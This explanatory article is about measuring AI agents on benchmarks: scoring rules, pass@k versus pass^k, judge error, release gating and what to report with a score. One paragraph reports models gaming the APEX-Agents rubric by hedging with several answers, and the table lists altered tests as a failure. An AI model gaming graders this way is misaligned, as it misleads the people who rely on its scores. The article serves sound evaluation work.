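*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks of how well agents speed up software. Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 pairs differently. Rescoring the first benchmark's outputs with the second's rule reduced the disagreement to 6 pairs, so the scoring rule explains some of it. Rescoring the second benchmark's outputs with the first's rule increased the disagreement.

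Agents can also learn to exploit a rubric. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) found that models raised their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer. The criteria checked only whether the right answer appeared, so extra guesses didn't lower the score. For the new edition, Mercor, the company that runs the APEX benchmarks, clarified the tasks, told agents not to hedge in this way and introduced a judge that gives a hedged item 0. Some older models' pass@1 scores were over 20% lower with this judge than with one that lacked the rule.

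The new judge also fails 8.0% of correct items, up from 5.3%. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, tasks now have about four criteria each. If the judge's errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass a four-criterion task only 72% of the time. But Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, so the errors must either cluster in a few attempts or be rarer than in the sample Mercor checked.

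When the new edition came out in September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass@1, 68.6%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, 56.3%. Astra had a lower pass@4 than other models with a similar pass@1, which makes it more like agent P.

### Which combination suits which use

The best combination depends mostly on who will notice a bad result and how serious the consequences would be. The amounts in the last column are rough starting points.

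| Use | Grader | Blockers | Summary over trials | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code a person will review | Tests, then a rubric for code quality | Broken features, altered tests, changes nobody requested | pass@1, or pass@k if the reviewer will look at k versions | About 50 of the changes that pass |
| Unattended customer service | Database and tool-call checks, with a model judge for the conversation | Unauthorised payments, skipped identity checks, leaked private data | pass@1 and pass^k for each type of request, and a count of blocker failures | Every blocker failure and about 300 random passes |
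| Research report | Source checks and a rubric applied by a model | Invented sources, an unsupported main conclusion | Mean score and worst-of-k | A quarter of the reports, each graded by two experts |
| Release test | The same checks and judge as for the previous version | Those of the product's intended use | Change in pass rate on each task | Every task that got worse and every blocker failure |

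A programmer who reviews an agent's code will catch many of its failures in a few minutes, so the agent's average success rate matters more than whether it succeeds every time. Anthropic says that pass@1 is often the most interesting measure for coding. If the programmer reads two versions, Q always supplies at least one good one, while P does so on only half the tasks. People still need to review some of the code that passes, since METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. With fifty reviews, they can estimate the acceptance rate to within about 14 percentage points.

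When a customer service agent works unattended, the customer gets its first attempt, whether or not it is correct. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls pass^k "the true measure of production readiness" for such agents. This claim is too strong, because P has a pass^4 of 50% and would still fail every customer who needed task 2. Results for each type of request are more useful, since the company can send the unreliable types to its staff. To be 95% confident that the agent succeeds on more than 95% of requests of one type, an evaluator needs 59 passes in a row. The 300 random transcripts are used instead to rule out a violation rate above 1% among the passes.

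Research reports are the hardest to summarise as passes and failures. Two judges may rank agents the same way but disagree about how good the reports are, as they did in *RubricAtlas*. A mean score from one judge can therefore be used to compare agents, but not to establish that a report is good enough to use. Anthropic recommends checking whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether the sources are authoritative. Worst-of-k is useful because a client who orders one report may not notice that it's bad.

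Each of these reports needs two experts, because with only one, the evaluator couldn't tell a mistake by the judge from an ordinary difference of opinion. In *EverydayBench*, for example, the kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.63, about the same as the 0.64 between the annotators themselves.

If a research task has a known numerical answer, a program should check the agent's answer against it. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), only 34.2% of runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed the check on the final answer.

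A release test asks whether a new version still does what the old one did. Anthropic advises building it from tasks that the agent already passes nearly 100% of the time, and adding harder tasks once the agent has mastered them. It's tempting to block the release after any failure. But if an unchanged agent passes 99% of its trials, its chance of passing three trials on each of 100 tasks is:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%

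This rule would block 95% of harmless releases. Blocking a release only when the agent fails the same task at least twice in three trials reduces false alarms to about 3%. But if the success rate on one task dropped to 50%, the test would miss the drop half the time, so the most important tasks need more trials. A blocker failure should immediately stop the release until somebody has read the transcript. The judge must also stay the same, because a stricter judge would make the new version look worse.

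### What to publish with a score

On Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the page for the original APEX-Agents tasks, GPT-6 Astra has the highest legal score, 67.9%, which is the average share of criteria met. Fable 5.1's similar score in the new edition, 68.6%, is the share of attempts that met every criterion, on revised tasks. A published score needs at least the name of the measure, the benchmark version, the numbers of tasks and trials, k, and the pass threshold. It also needs a margin of error, the judge's name and version, and how often the judge wrongly passes or fails work.

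Evaluators also need to say how they scored runs that didn't finish. *APEX-Agents* counts a run as a failure if it takes more than 250 steps, which happened to 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's. As a result, Kimi has a lower pass rate than GPT-OSS, at 4.0% against 4.7%. Without those runs, Kimi would be ahead, at 5.7% against 5.0%. *EverydayBench* repeats interrupted attempts until one finishes. APEX-Accounting seems to have the fairest rule, which gives a run 0 if the model caused the failure and excludes it if the cause was outside the model's control, such as a fault at the model's provider.

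The settings can matter as much as the model. On Claw-Eval's office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Pass^3 of 32.3% with a low reasoning budget and 55.9% with a high one, while GPT-5.4's score changed by less than four points. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents' tools, ran APEX-Agents with each provider's default reasoning effort and an older version of the software. According to the paper, its scores therefore can't be compared directly with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum effort.

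If a model plays the user, evaluators should name that model too. In Claw-Eval's consultations, Claude Opus 4.6 played both the user and the judge. When GPT-5.4 took over both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Pass^3 fell from 65.8% to 34.2%, and GPT-5.4's own score fell from 60.5% to 47.4%, which put Gemini behind GPT-5.4.

When a task relies on live websites, the report should also include the date of grading. *EverydayBench* graded one fixed set of outputs three times. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days because prices and other details on the cited websites had changed.

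Evaluators help readers most by publishing every trial's score on every criterion, including the trials they excluded and why. Readers can then rescore the trials with a different threshold or k, or fail any trial that misses a particular criterion.
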